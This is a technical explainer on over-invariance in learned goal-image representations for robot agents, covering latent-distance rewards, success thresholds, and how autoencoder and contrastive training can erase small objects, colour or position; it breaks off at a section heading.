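# Over-invariance in learned goal representations: when an agent's measure of success ignores features the person cared about

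## How a learned representation judges whether a goal has been reached

A goal image is a picture of a state that a person wants a machine to bring about. Suppose someone gives a robot arm a photograph of a red block on a tray as its goal. The arm puts a blue block on the tray and stops, because its software has compared the camera view with the photograph and scored the two as close enough. The person can see that the task isn't done, because the block is the wrong color.

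Goal images are popular in robotics research because nobody has to write a reward function for every task or fit sensors that track every object, and a trained system can take on a new task as soon as someone supplies a new picture. In many current systems, deciding whether two pictures show the same outcome depends mostly on a neural network, which usually hasn't been trained on what this particular person would accept. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the software compares the lists. Over-invariance occurs when the numbers hardly change even though something the person cares about does. For example, if they hardly change when a red block becomes a blue one, colour can hardly affect the result.

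### From two pictures to a verdict

The network that turns a picture into numbers is an encoder, and the resulting vector is the picture's embedding. Write $e$ for the encoder, $g$ for the goal image and $s$ for what the camera shows now. The agent computes $e(g)$ once, at the start. At every later step it computes $e(s)$ and measures how far apart the two vectors lie, most simply by the ordinary Euclidean length:

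$$D(s,g) = \lVert e(s) - e(g) \rVert$$

This is the latent distance. A property of the scene that leaves no trace in either vector can't affect it.

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, turned the latent distance into a reward. Their encoder came from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then tries to rebuild the image from it. They trained the autoencoder on images collected while a simulated robot arm moved at random (10,000 images for most tasks). They then gave the arm a reward of $-D$ at each step, which rises towards zero as the two embeddings approach each other. The policy, which picks the arm's actions, practised on "imagined" goals drawn from the autoencoder's latent space. The training used no success labels or measurements of where the objects were.

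The general form of this reward includes a matrix that can weight some directions of the embedding more heavily than others. Nair and colleagues tried weights based on the encoder's variances but got worse results, which they suspected was because very small variances had produced drastically large rewards. They settled on equal weights. With equal weights, the encoder still determines how much each feature counts, because features that it spreads out more in the embedding affect the reward more.

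*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that set their own goals and defines a goal as an embedding paired with a function that measures progress towards it. For image goals, that function usually takes one of two forms. The dense form is the negative distance, as above, which does not by itself determine whether the goal has been reached. The sparse form gives a reward of 1 when $D$ falls below a fixed success threshold and 0 otherwise.

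The exploration method Latent Go-Explore relies on such a threshold. Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022) tested it on a maze, a simulated arm and two Atari games in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*. The agent follows a chain of subgoals and moves on to the next one as soon as its latent distance to the current one drops below the cut-off. Gallouédec and Dellandréa called this rule naive and said that it depends crucially on the representation. Other designs use a graded score instead of a cut-off. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) averages the squared distance to the nearest embeddings of known successes and converts this average, $d$, into a score, $\exp(-d/\tau)$, with a scale $\tau$ that engineers tune for each task. The score lies between 0 and 1, but the paper warns that it is not a calibrated probability of success.

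Much of the recent work replaces the trained policy with planning. The planner uses a world model, a network that predicts what follows from an action, often directly in embedding space. The planner proposes a batch of candidate action sequences, and the world model predicts the embedding at the end of each. The planner scores each candidate by the distance from its predicted embedding to $e(g)$, draws new candidates around the best ones, and repeats the process a few times. The robot executes only the first action of the best sequence before it observes the scene again and replans.

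In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on a real Franka arm with a single goal image per task and a world model of up to 8 billion parameters. The largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping attempts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. Scoring by the distance between two embeddings is standard in the field, and every goal-image planner reviewed in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses some norm of their difference.

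A planner doesn't need a threshold. In the pick-and-place runs of *V-JEPA 2* (2025), an earlier model in the same line as RoboJEPA, the system worked through three goal images in a row, switching to the next after a fixed number of steps. Without a threshold, a mistaken judgment that the goal has been reached shows up as inaction. Once the blue block is on the tray, the distance is about as low as it will go and no candidate action lowers it, so the arm stays where it is.

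The latent distance is therefore used both to guide the agent when it is far from the goal and to judge the result when it is near, and it can fail at either. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, studied a ball that has to reach the next room through a doorway. The raw distance could be low just across the wall from the goal, where the picture looks right but the route is long, and the planner reached the goal in 27 of 50 test cases. With a small correction fitted on top of the same encoder, it reached the goal in 49. You et al. found something similar in another two-room task. For one goal that they plotted, latent distance ordered positions well within 12 pixels of the goal (a rank correlation of 0.91 with the length of the remaining path) but was useless over the whole map (−0.17). When guidance fails,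 the agent gets stuck, which is usually visible. Over-invariance causes errors in judging the result, close to the goal, where these distances otherwise work best.

### Why not compare the pixels directly?

The simplest alternative skips the encoder and compares the two images pixel by pixel. Nair and colleagues rejected it because similar states of the world can have extremely different pixel values. A slight change in lighting, for example, alters nearly every pixel without changing anything about the task.

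*Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) shows the problem with pixel distance in a single successful run, in which a simulated point reaches its target after four seconds. Until the point was close, the pixel distance stayed at one noisy level and carried no information about progress. Even after the point arrived, the distance never fell to zero, because no two observations matched exactly. A pixel-wise cost also gives large objects more weight than small ones (*Know Thyself*, 2021). The largest moving object in view is often the robot's own arm, so the planner often matches the arm's position in the goal image and neglects the object that the task is about.

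The evidence that a learned distance works better than pixel distance is decent but not one-sided. On a simulated puck-pushing task, Nair and colleagues changed only the reward and found that the policy learned faster from latent distance than from pixel distance. When they tested their method on a physical arm, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its target over 15 runs, measured by hand, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline that used raw pixels throughout. That baseline differed in more than its reward, so the simulated comparison better isolates the effect of the distance measure.

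The hand measurements also showed that the encoder was still tracking the puck, which the learning curve could not show. Nobody had the puck's true position during training on the physical robot, so the curve plotted the latent-distance reward itself. That reward can keep rising even if the encoder has stopped tracking the puck.

*Hierarchical Foresight* (2019) also compared the two costs, again with an embedding from a variational autoencoder, but found that pixel distance worked better. Its planner had to arrange green blocks, and at the three difficulty levels it succeeded 93%, 68% and 33% of the time with pixel distance, against 62%, 49% and 23% with latent distance. The latent cost guided the planner most of the way, but it was close to zero whenever the blocks were reasonably near each other, so the planner often stopped close to the goal without reaching it.

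Using an encoder does not necessarily stop the measure from putting too much weight on the arm. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) shows a planner with an autoencoder distance that matches the arm's position without doing the task. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues give the clearest numbers in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021). They trained the same agent with two measures of closeness. One was the cosine distance between latent states, which favors matching the whole image. The other was a learned estimate of how many time steps separate one state from another. An arm can change its pose in a few steps, so the time-based measure puts little weight on the arm and more on the objects.

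| Test goals | Success with cosine distance | Success with time-based distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen objects | 6% | 38% |
| Two blocks and two bins | 46% | 69% |
| Four-legged robot, body poses | 56% | 31% |
| Walking robot, body poses | 73% | 37% |

The ranking reverses in the lower half of the table. The goal in those rows is entirely a matter of the robot's pose, so a distance dominated by the robot's body suits the task. The cosine distance is computed the same way in all four rows, and whether letting the robot's body dominate is a fault depends on what the person asked for.

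### Two errors, measured against the person's verdict

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) make this dependence explicit for image classifiers. They start from an oracle $o$, such as a human judge, who assigns the correct class to any input. A change $\Delta x$ to an image $x$ is semantic if it changes the oracle's answer, $o(x) \neq o(x+\Delta x)$, and a nuisance if it does not, $o(x) = o(x+\Delta x)$. A classifier is too sensitive when a nuisance change alters its output, and too invariant when a semantic change does not. They built images that show excessive invariance in networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

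The person who set the task judges whether it is "done" or "not done". A feature of the scene is relevant if that judgment depends on its value. Over-invariance means that the embedding, or the distances computed from it, change too little when a relevant feature changes. Distractor sensitivity is the opposite error, in which latent distance changes a lot when only an irrelevant feature has changed. A false success is a state that the agent counts as the goal but the person does not.

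Jacobsen and colleagues require the network's output, or its activations at some layer, to be exactly the same before and after the change. The equivalent for an encoder is aliasing, where two different states receive the same embedding. This condition is stricter than necessary for an agent that uses a threshold to judge whether it has reached its goal, because a difference too small to cross the threshold does the same harm as no difference.

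Whether an encoder makes either error depends on what the person wants. Someone who only wants the tray occupied will be happy with the blue block. For that person, an encoder that discards colour makes no mistake, and one that reacts strongly to colour shows distractor sensitivity. The photograph shows the block's colour, the angle of the arm and the light from the window, but nothing in it indicates which of these matter to the person who took it.

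A goal image provides a reference state but doesn't specify which of its features count. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) makes that information explicit for robots whose state is available as a list of coordinates. It defines a goal as a reference state plus a query, which is a string of ones and zeros that marks which coordinates count. The rest are treated as nuisance variables. One of the paper's goals tests only a cube's position, to within 4 cm, and another tests only the cube's rotation.

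*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) sets out two requirements for a good goal representation, which roughly mirror the two errors. The representation should keep enough information for the best possible behaviour (sufficiency) and drop whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal (noise invariance). Both requirements concern what the representation contains, which is not enough for an agent that compares embeddings by distance, because a feature can be present in the vector and still barely affect the distance.

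Over-invariance is also harder to notice than distractor sensitivity. An agent with distractor sensitivity keeps working after the task is finished, or doesn't report that it is finished, and an observer can see the mistake. An over-invariant agent stops and reports success before the goal has been reached, so its behavior doesn't reveal the error.

### Three routes to a false success

A toy embedding with two coordinates is enough to show how the blue block gets through. One coordinate is the arm's position. The other is the block's colour multiplied by $\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is a number fixed by the encoder's training. The squared latent distance is then

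$$D^2 = (\text{arm offset})^2 + w\,(\text{colour difference})^2$$

Let the colour difference between red and blue be 1, and let the agent declare success whenever $D$ is below 0.5.

If $w = 0$, training has removed colour from the embedding. When the arm is in the right place, the blue block gives a distance of 0, the same as a perfect result, which is called aliasing. Any threshold that rejects the blue block also rejects the goal, and no later processing of the embedding can recover the colour.

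If $w = 0.04$, the blue block gives a distance of 0.2, which still counts as a success. But the embedding still contains the colour. Multiplying the second coordinate by 5 recovers it exactly, so a probe (a small model trained to read a feature out of a frozen embedding) would identify the colour every time. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and Zhong, 2026) describes this in object manipulation, where the state that decides success can stay accurately decodable while barely influencing latent distance.

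Unweighted averaging may be one cause. The encoder that Mylonas and Spyropoulos used divides each image into 256 patches, and their raw cost averages the squared differences over all of them. A block that covers four patches accounts for under 2% of the terms in that average, although the encoder's attention layers may carry some information about the block's colour into other patches.

The threshold is the remaining suspect. These are the verdicts for $w = 0.04$ at the original setting and at a tighter one:

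| State | Latent distance | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 | The person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red block, arm in place | 0 | success | success | done |
| Red block, arm 0.15 away | 0.15 | success | failure | done |
| Blue block, arm in place | 0.2 | success | failure | not done |

Tightening the threshold to 0.1 rejects the blue block, but it also rejects a good result in which the arm has come to rest slightly to one side, which the person doesn't care about. A threshold of 0.18 would get all three rows right, but only because the harmless offset here is no larger than 0.15. The wrong block can come as close as $\sqrt{w}$ to the goal, so a threshold that separates good results from bad exists only if every harmless arm offset is smaller than $\sqrt{w}$. If the arm rested 0.3 away in this example, no threshold would work. Lowering the threshold to correct over-invariance to colour worsens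 distractor sensitivity to the arm, because both features contribute to the same distance. With $w = 0.16$, the blue block is at 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 is too loose, and any threshold between 0.15 and 0.4 would work for harmless offsets of up to 0.15.

Thresholds cause trouble even when no embedding is involved. Robot benchmarks usually decide success by comparing the true positions of objects, read from the simulator, with limits set by hand. In a task of putting a pudding in a basket, *SPECOLA* (2026) found one attempt that passed by 0.056 mm and another that failed by 14.9 mm, although the two outcomes differed by less than the width of the pudding. People can at least inspect and dispute a limit in millimetres, whereas a latent threshold of 0.5 applies to a distance that combines arm, colour and lighting in proportions nobody chose. *GORDON* (2026) keeps the latent distance as a training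 signal but adds a separate classifier to confirm success, on the grounds that several states can lie close to the goal and still fail.

In the robot's logs, a loose threshold, an underweighted feature and an erased feature all appear as a low distance and the wrong block. For example, the near-zero cost that *Hierarchical Foresight* reported for roughly placed blocks could mean that the autoencoder had erased their exact positions, or that it had kept them at a tiny scale. A loose threshold needs a new value, while an underweighted feature needs a new way of measuring distance on the same embedding. An erased feature needs another encoder or another source of information about the scene. Recovering the blocks' exact positions from the embedding with a probe would rule out erasure, but failing to recover them would be weaker evidence, since the positions might be stored in a form that the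 probe was too simple to read.

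## Small objects lost when training rewards pixel reconstruction

In one common family of encoders, erased features (the case $w = 0$ above) are a direct, unintended result of training. These encoders learn by reconstructing images, and training scores each reconstruction pixel by pixel. A small object, such as the block on the tray, covers few pixels, so a reconstruction that leaves it out scores only slightly worse than a perfect one, even if the object is all that the person cares about.

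### What an autoencoder learns to keep

An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder, a second network that turns the vector back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, summed over all the pixels. The vector contains far fewer numbers than the image, so some information is usually lost.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Nair and colleagues used for their latent-distance reward, adds a second cost. For each image, its encoder produces a small cloud of possible vectors, described by a mean and a variance for every coordinate, and the decoder works from a random draw. The training loss compares each cloud with a fixed reference distribution called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian. The comparison uses the KL divergence, which is zero when the cloud matches the prior and grows as the cloud becomes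 more specific to its image. In effect, the loss charges for information. Averaged over the training images, and leaving out constants, it is

$$\frac{1}{2\eta^2}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $x$ is the image and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. Engineers choose the KL weight $\beta$. The other constant, $\eta^2$, is the noise variance that the decoder assumes in each pixel, and a larger value makes pixel errors count for less.

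When the encoder's distribution along some coordinate matches the prior for every image, that coordinate adds nothing to the training penalty and carries no information. Researchers call this posterior collapse. If it happens to the coordinate that would have recorded the block, pictures with and without the block get the same embedding.

### Why the small object goes first

Suppose that a scene has several features that vary independently, and treat each one as Gaussian. Let $v_i$ be the variance of feature $i$, added up over all the pixels that it changes. With $R_i$ bits of information about the feature, the best possible reconstruction still has an expected squared error of $v_i\,2^{-2R_i}$, so each extra bit cuts the remaining error to a quarter. If a bit costs $\lambda$, the total to minimise is

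$$\sum_i v_i\,2^{-2R_i}+\lambda\sum_i R_i$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $R_i$ to zero gives $2\ln 2\cdot v_i\,2^{-2R_i}=\lambda$. Every feature that gets any bits therefore ends up with the same remaining error, $T=\lambda/(2\ln 2)$. Solving for the bits, which can't be negative, gives

$$R_i=\max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{v_i}{T}\right)$$

A feature with a variance below $T$ gets no bits, because even the first fraction of a bit would reduce the error too little to be worth using. This rule is known as reverse water-filling, with $T$ as the water level. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) states it for a fixed budget of bits and notes that, when the budget is small, the best code sends no information about some of the lowest-variance components. *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) derives the rule for a fixed error budget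 and proves that the best allocation is unique, so no equally good allocation includes the components it leaves out.

A VAE whose encoder and decoder are both linear follows this rule exactly. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, solved for the best such model and found that a feature survives only if its variance exceeds $\beta\eta^2$, the KL weight times the decoder's noise variance. That product is the water level $T$. Each surviving coordinate in their solution carries $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(v_i/T)$ bits of information.

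Suppose an object covers 9 pixels, appears in half the images, and differs from the background by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each of its pixels has a variance of $0.5\times0.5\times0.5^2=0.0625$. All nine change together, so the feature's variance is $9\times0.0625\approx0.56$. A robot arm that covers 400 pixels, with the same contrast and also present in half the images, has a variance of 25. At $T=1$, the arm gets 2.3 bits and the object gets none. The decoder's lowest-error output is then a smudge at half contrast in every picture, whether or not the object is there.

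The small object is still lost without the Gaussian assumption. Recording whether it is present takes one bit. At $T=1$ each bit adds a penalty of $2\ln 2\approx1.39$ in units of squared error, and this one would reduce the error by only 0.56. The same bit used for the arm would reduce it by 25. Recording the small object's position isn't worthwhile either. If the object is always in view but could be in any of 16 separate places, recording which one takes 4 bits, which add a penalty of 5.5 and reduce the error by 2.1. For the arm, those 4 bits would reduce the error by 94.

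Ignoring small differences in position adds even less to the reconstruction error. Moving a 3-by-3-pixel object completely clear of its original position changes 18 pixels, but moving it by one pixel changes only 6. This is one possible explanation for the near-zero cost that *Hierarchical Foresight* reported for roughly placed blocks.

Real encoders aren't linear, but Wang and Ziyin also trained small nonlinear VAEs with five latent coordinates on handwritten digits, raising the KL weight step by step. Coordinates collapsed roughly where the linear theory predicted, and the generated digits grew blurrier and more alike. At a weight of about 5, the model had collapsed completely and its output was constant. This supports using the threshold as a rough guide for nonlinear networks, although digits on a plain background are much simpler than a robot's camera view.

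### Evidence from agents

Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, called this failure "object vanishing" in their work on Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model partly by reconstructing camera images and then trains its policy on imagined sequences. In Dreamer's reconstructions, small or thin objects that mattered for the task appeared in the wrong place. They blamed the pixel loss, because errors on a small object are insignificant next to errors on the rest of the image.

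They removed the decoder and trained the encoder with a contrastive objective, which rewards embeddings that distinguish images from one another. Scores rose on all five tasks where they considered vanishing critical. The largest gain came on Reacher-hard, in which a two-link arm has to reach a target. Dreamer scored 8 out of a possible 1,000, and the new version scored 868. On three tasks with larger objects, there was no significant difference.

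However, these scores don't isolate the effect of the pixel loss, because the new version also trained on randomly cropped images. Without the cropping, it scored 11 on Reacher-hard, about the same as Dreamer. When Okada and Taniguchi swapped Dreamer's decoder for a simpler contrastive objective, the score was 115, so removing the decoder was not enough to solve the task.

Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*. They kept the method the same and trained Dreamer on a Reacher task with targets of different sizes. The smaller the target, the less well the model represented it. With targets less than 5 pixels across, the model struggled to predict the target's position, and the policy struggled to reach it. Results with a single-pixel target were as bad as when the target was invisible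 and the agent received its position only as coordinates. The decoder had to reconstruct those coordinates too, but they were at most three numbers alongside a whole image.

Ferraro and colleagues could see the failure because the agent's value network, which predicts future reward, gave low values when the target was tiny. They had defined the reward as the distance between measured positions, so it didn't depend on what the encoder kept. An agent that computes its reward from latent distance lacks this check, because any target its encoder leaves out is also missing from the reward.

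Whether a small object is lost also depends on the background. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, shrank two simulated running and walking robots to half their usual length and height, a quarter of the pixel area. On plain backgrounds, DreamerV3 (a later version of Dreamer) and their own method, StarWM, still earned about their usual returns. When videos played behind the robot, every method tested did worse than with a full-size robot. StarWM's return on the walking task fell from about 850 to 350 with random video frames as the background. One of the methods doesn't reconstruct pixels, so the pixel loss can't be the only cause.

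Reverse water-filling does predict some interaction of this kind if the total number of bits is fixed instead of the penalty per bit. If the arm and the small object from the earlier example share 4 bits, the water level is 0.23 and the object gets 0.6 bits. Adding one background feature as large as the arm raises the level to 1.56. The two large features then take 2 bits each and the object gets none, although its size and contrast haven't changed. Networks have limited capacity, so a busy background can make a network lose an object that it would keep against a plain background.

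Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained probes on DreamerV3's embeddings of a single geometric shape. With the shape in a fixed place on a blank background, the probes identified which of four shapes it was perfectly. When only the position was randomized, their accuracy was 99.9%. With random video frames behind the shape, it fell to 69%, and after the model had imagined 15 steps ahead it was 29%, close to the 25% expected by chance. The probes could still identify the shape's colour with 99.7% accuracy after those 15 steps. Changing the colour affects every pixel in the shape, whereas swapping one shape for another of similar size mostly changes pixels near the edge.

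They then put a large and a small shape in the same picture. The probe for the small shape's form reached only 40% on DreamerV3's embedding of the current image, where chance was again 25%, yet the embedding recorded both shapes' positions precisely. So an embedding can lose much of the information about an object's form and still keep its position. A goal image showing a small triangle could get the same embedding as a picture with a small square in the same place, and an agent that produced the square would wrongly be counted as successful.

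The closest evidence for goal images comes from Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *ROLL*. Their baseline, Skew-Fit, rewards a simulated arm by the latent distance in a VAE that encodes the whole scene. The task was to push a puck past hurdles to the place shown in the goal image. When the arm and the puck were in different places in that image, the baseline's policy always lined up the arm and neglected the puck. This could happen because the encoder had erased the puck, or because it had kept the puck but the arm dominated the distance.

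### Why masked autoencoders can lose positions too

Masked autoencoders are trained on a harder version of the same task. Training cuts each image into square patches, hides most of them (typically 75%), and has the network reconstruct the hidden patches from the visible ones. The standard version counts pixel errors only on the hidden patches.

If a cup fits inside one patch, that patch is hidden three times out of four, and the visible patches may hold few clues to where the cup is. The prediction with the lowest squared error is then an average over the possibilities, which is a blur. The network can do better if the arm's pose or another visible part of the scene reveals the cup's position. In the remaining cases the encoder receives the patch with the cup, but the loss doesn't count errors on that patch, so recording the cup's exact position helps little except to rule out other locations.

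Seo, Hafner and colleagues (2022), in *Masked World Models for Visual Control*, found this problem in two simulated manipulation tasks, where a masked autoencoder was poor at predicting the position of a cup or a block within hidden patches. Smaller patches would help but require much more computation. Instead, they ran the image through a few convolutional layers first and hid some of the resulting features rather than the raw patches. Convolution mixes neighbouring pixels, so the visible features contain some information about the hidden areas, which the network can learn to use. They also measured reconstruction error over the whole image.

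With this encoder, their agent succeeded on 81.7% of attempts across 50 manipulation tasks, compared with 67.9% for DreamerV2. The gap was much wider in a task where the arm had to reach a red block whose position changed between trials. DreamerV2 failed to capture the block's position and succeeded less than 20% of the time, while the new agent succeeded more than 80% of the time. Seo and colleagues also built the agent on a frozen VAE, and it failed most of the tasks they tested it on.

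Seo and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the task's reward, and performance dropped significantly without this objective. Hiding features worked better than hiding patches even when both versions predicted reward, so the masking scheme matters, but reconstruction alone apparently didn't capture everything the tasks needed. In the red-block task, the world model's predictions left out the blue and orange blocks, which the autoencoder had kept. That omission is harmless for this task but would be a problem if someone supplied a goal image about the orange block.

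### What the remedies need to know

The simplest fix is to lower the water level by using a smaller KL weight or assuming less noise. Wang and Ziyin showed that, in the linear model with fixed decoder noise, a small enough KL weight always prevents collapse. But lowering the level doesn't change the order in which features are recovered. A faint shadow that darkens 400 pixels by 0.1 in half the images has a variance of 1.0, nearly twice that of the 9-pixel object. Any level low enough to keep the object also keeps the shadow, which gets more bits. Reducing over-invariance this way therefore also makes the representation sensitive to distractors. Wang and Ziyin note that some collapse may be desirable, because discarding weak features can remove noise.

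Reweighting the loss does change the order. If training multiplies the squared error on the object's pixels by some weight, it multiplies the object's effective variance by the same amount. At $T=1$ the results are:

| Weight on the object's pixels | Effective variance | Bits | Variance of the object's coordinate in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
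| 7.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 44 | 25 | 2.3 | 0.96 |

The last column is $1-T/v$, which follows from Wang and Ziyin's solution when the prior has a variance of 1. A weight of just over 1.8 raises the object's share above zero, but the object would still barely affect a latent distance. Encoding one full bit about the object requires a weight of about 7, and matching the arm requires 44.

Ferraro and colleagues tried this kind of reweighting on Reacher and a cube-moving task, multiplying the target's share of the reconstruction loss by different coefficients. Very high coefficients improved the target's reconstruction enough for the agent to learn the task. But the best coefficient could vary with the complexity of the environment and with how much else the observation contained, so they expected each new setting to need extensive tuning. They preferred to give the target's coordinates directly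 to the policy and compute the reward from positions. For Dreamer, this raised the average score over four tasks from 0.32 to 0.60, where 1 is expert performance. The method bypasses the representation and assumes that someone can supply the coordinates.

A reweighted loss is hard to tune, but the bigger problem is that an engineer has to know which pixels matter before training the encoder. The person usually provides a goal image afterwards, and may care about an object that nobody thought to weight more heavily.

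Wang and colleagues avoided naming the object by assuming that it is whatever moves and isn't the robot. Their system, ROLL, subtracts the static background and the arm from each image, and a second VAE encodes what remains. Latent distance in this second embedding followed the object's true distance from the goal much more closely than before. Final results were clearly better on four of the five tasks and about the same on the fifth, opening a door. The assumption suits pucks and doors but would fail for the body-pose goals that Mendonca and colleagues tested, where the person's request is about the robot itself.

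Another option is to give up pixel reconstruction, as many current systems do, including those that learn by predicting embeddings. The argument about pixel area then no longer applies directly, but the representation can still lose other features. On Walker-walk, a simulated walking task, Okada and Taniguchi's version without a decoder scored 469 against Dreamer's 955. It also lagged on two other locomotion tasks, and on one of them the floor's checkered pattern disappeared from its predictions. The camera followed the robot, so the agent could judge its speed only from the floor moving past. Okada and Taniguchi suspected that the robot's posture alone was enough to tell the training images apart, so the model could satisfy the contrastive objective without recording the floor.

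StarWM keeps the reconstruction objective but limits what can enter the world model. An attention module selects regions of the image, and a separate stream, which the agent discards when it plans, takes in the rest. Two signals train the attention module. One rewards features that reveal the agent's last action, and the other rewards features that stay similar from one frame to the next. On the test with two shapes, a probe identified the small shape's form from StarWM's embedding about 99% of the time, compared with 40% for DreamerV3's.

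These signals can also miss objects. Zhang and colleagues added an object that the agent could not affect and that stayed still throughout each episode. With random frames in the background, a probe recovered the object's position well, explaining about 80% of the variance. With a continuous video, it explained at most 13%, because the video was just as steady and the second signal captured it instead. The Reacher target also never moves. With a continuous video behind it, StarWM scored 391, while DreamerV3, whose supposedly cruder objective is to reconstruct everything, kept the target and scored 881.

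Adding reward prediction to the attention signals raised StarWM's score to 789. Zhang and colleagues argue that observations alone don't show whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters for the task, and that reward supplies that information. An encoder trained before anyone has chosen a goal image has no such reward to learn from.

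## Colour and position lost when training asks for invariance

Many widely used encoders are trained to give two altered copies of the same image nearly the same embedding, rather than to reconstruct its pixels. The alterations, called augmentations, usually include enlarging a random crop, mirroring the image, shifting its colours and blurring it. Engineers choose alterations that leave the type of object recognisable, because encoders are usually tested on naming objects. A cat is still recognisable as a cat after its colours shift, but the same shift can make a red block orange.

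In invariance training, engineers deliberately train a model to be insensitive to colour, whereas an autoencoder loses a small block as a side effect of counting pixel errors.

### What the loss rewards

Matching the copies isn't enough by itself, because a network could do that by giving every image the same vector. Contrastive learning rules this out by making the network pick each copy's partner out of a crowd. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, the best-known version. Take a batch of $K$ images and make two copies of each, with embeddings $z_i$ and $z'_i$ scaled to length 1. The loss for image $i$, in the form known as InfoNCE, is

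$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z'_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_i\cdot z'_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true partner among the $K$ candidates. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the candidates most similar to the image.

A feature helps here only if it makes the true partner easier to find. The best possible score for a pair of copies $x$ and $x'$ is, up to a constant, the logarithm of $p(x'\mid x)/p(x')$, which measures how much likelier $x'$ is as the partner of $x$ than as a random candidate. Split each copy into its hue $h$ and everything else, $a$. If the augmentation gives every copy a fresh random hue, then

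$$\frac{p(x'\mid x)}{p(x')}=\frac{p(a'\mid a)\,p(h')}{p(a')\,p(h')}=\frac{p(a'\mid a)}{p(a')}$$

Storing the hue can't help find the partner, and any effect the hue has on the similarity score adds noise and raises the loss.

Standard augmentations differ in how thoroughly they randomize a feature. Mirroring randomizes handedness completely, because the usual recipe flips each copy with probability one half, so the handedness of one copy doesn't predict that of the other. On a bare, symmetrical table, a cup to the left of a plate and a cup to the right of it are mirror images, and the loss does not reward the encoder for separating them. Cropping randomizes where objects appear in the frame, but two objects inside the same crop keep their relative positions. That may be why random crops helped Okada and Taniguchi's agent in the Reacher task.

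The colour shift is milder. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) lists settings that move hue by at most a tenth of the colour circle, or 36 degrees, and turn one copy in five grey. Both copies therefore keep some colour in about 64% of pairs. Red and blue are 120 degrees apart, so they usually remain distinguishable, but red and orange are only about 30 degrees apart and are easy to confuse. In theory, this recipe should blur fine differences in hue and partly preserve coarse ones.

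### When a randomized feature disappears completely

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved what happens in the ideal case. They describe an image as $x=f(c,s)$, where $f$ renders the picture from two groups of hidden variables. The content $c$ is whatever the augmentation never changes, and the style $s$ is whatever it may change. The theorem concerns an encoder $g$ that minimizes

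$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2-H(g(x))$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered copy and $H$ is entropy, which is high when embeddings are spread out evenly. InfoNCE approaches a loss of this form as the number of candidates grows. At the minimum, $g(x)=h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so the embedding holds all of the content and nothing else about the image.

The proof works because any dependence on style would make some copies disagree, which raises the first term, and dropping part of the content would leave the embeddings less spread out than they could be, which raises the second.

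If the augmentation randomizes colour, the theorem predicts aliasing between the red block and the blue one. The engineer's choice of augmentations determines what counts as "content" in this sense, regardless of what a person cares about.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The rendering function must be smooth and invertible, the hidden variables must be continuous with a density that is positive almost everywhere, and every style variable must have some chance of changing to any of a range of nearby values. The embedding must have exactly as many dimensions as the content, and training must reach the global minimum with unlimited data. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the encoder spare dimensions, it used them to store some style, because this raises the entropy.

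They also found that an embedding can seem to retain style it has lost. On synthetic data, a predictor working from the embedding recovered the content almost perfectly. It explained only 7% of the variance in style when style and content were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. If most cubes in the training images are red, a probe could predict "red" from the shape alone, and would then predict "red" for a blue cube too.

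They then rendered images of seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight and trained SimCLR-style encoders with different augmentations. The first column below is accuracy, where chance is 0.14, and the others give the share of variance that a predictor could explain:

| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
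| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Colour distortion removed hue, as predicted. The 0.30 in the last row probably comes from guessing hue from the object's class, since von Kügelgen and colleagues got the same figure when they randomized the hues directly in the renderer.

The rows with crops are harder to reconcile with the theorem. The encoder lost position when trained with small crops alone but kept it when colour distortion was added, so cropping can't have made position useless. More likely, the background's hue was enough to match the copies, so the encoder trained on crops alone learned nothing else.

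### What the lost colour and orientation cost
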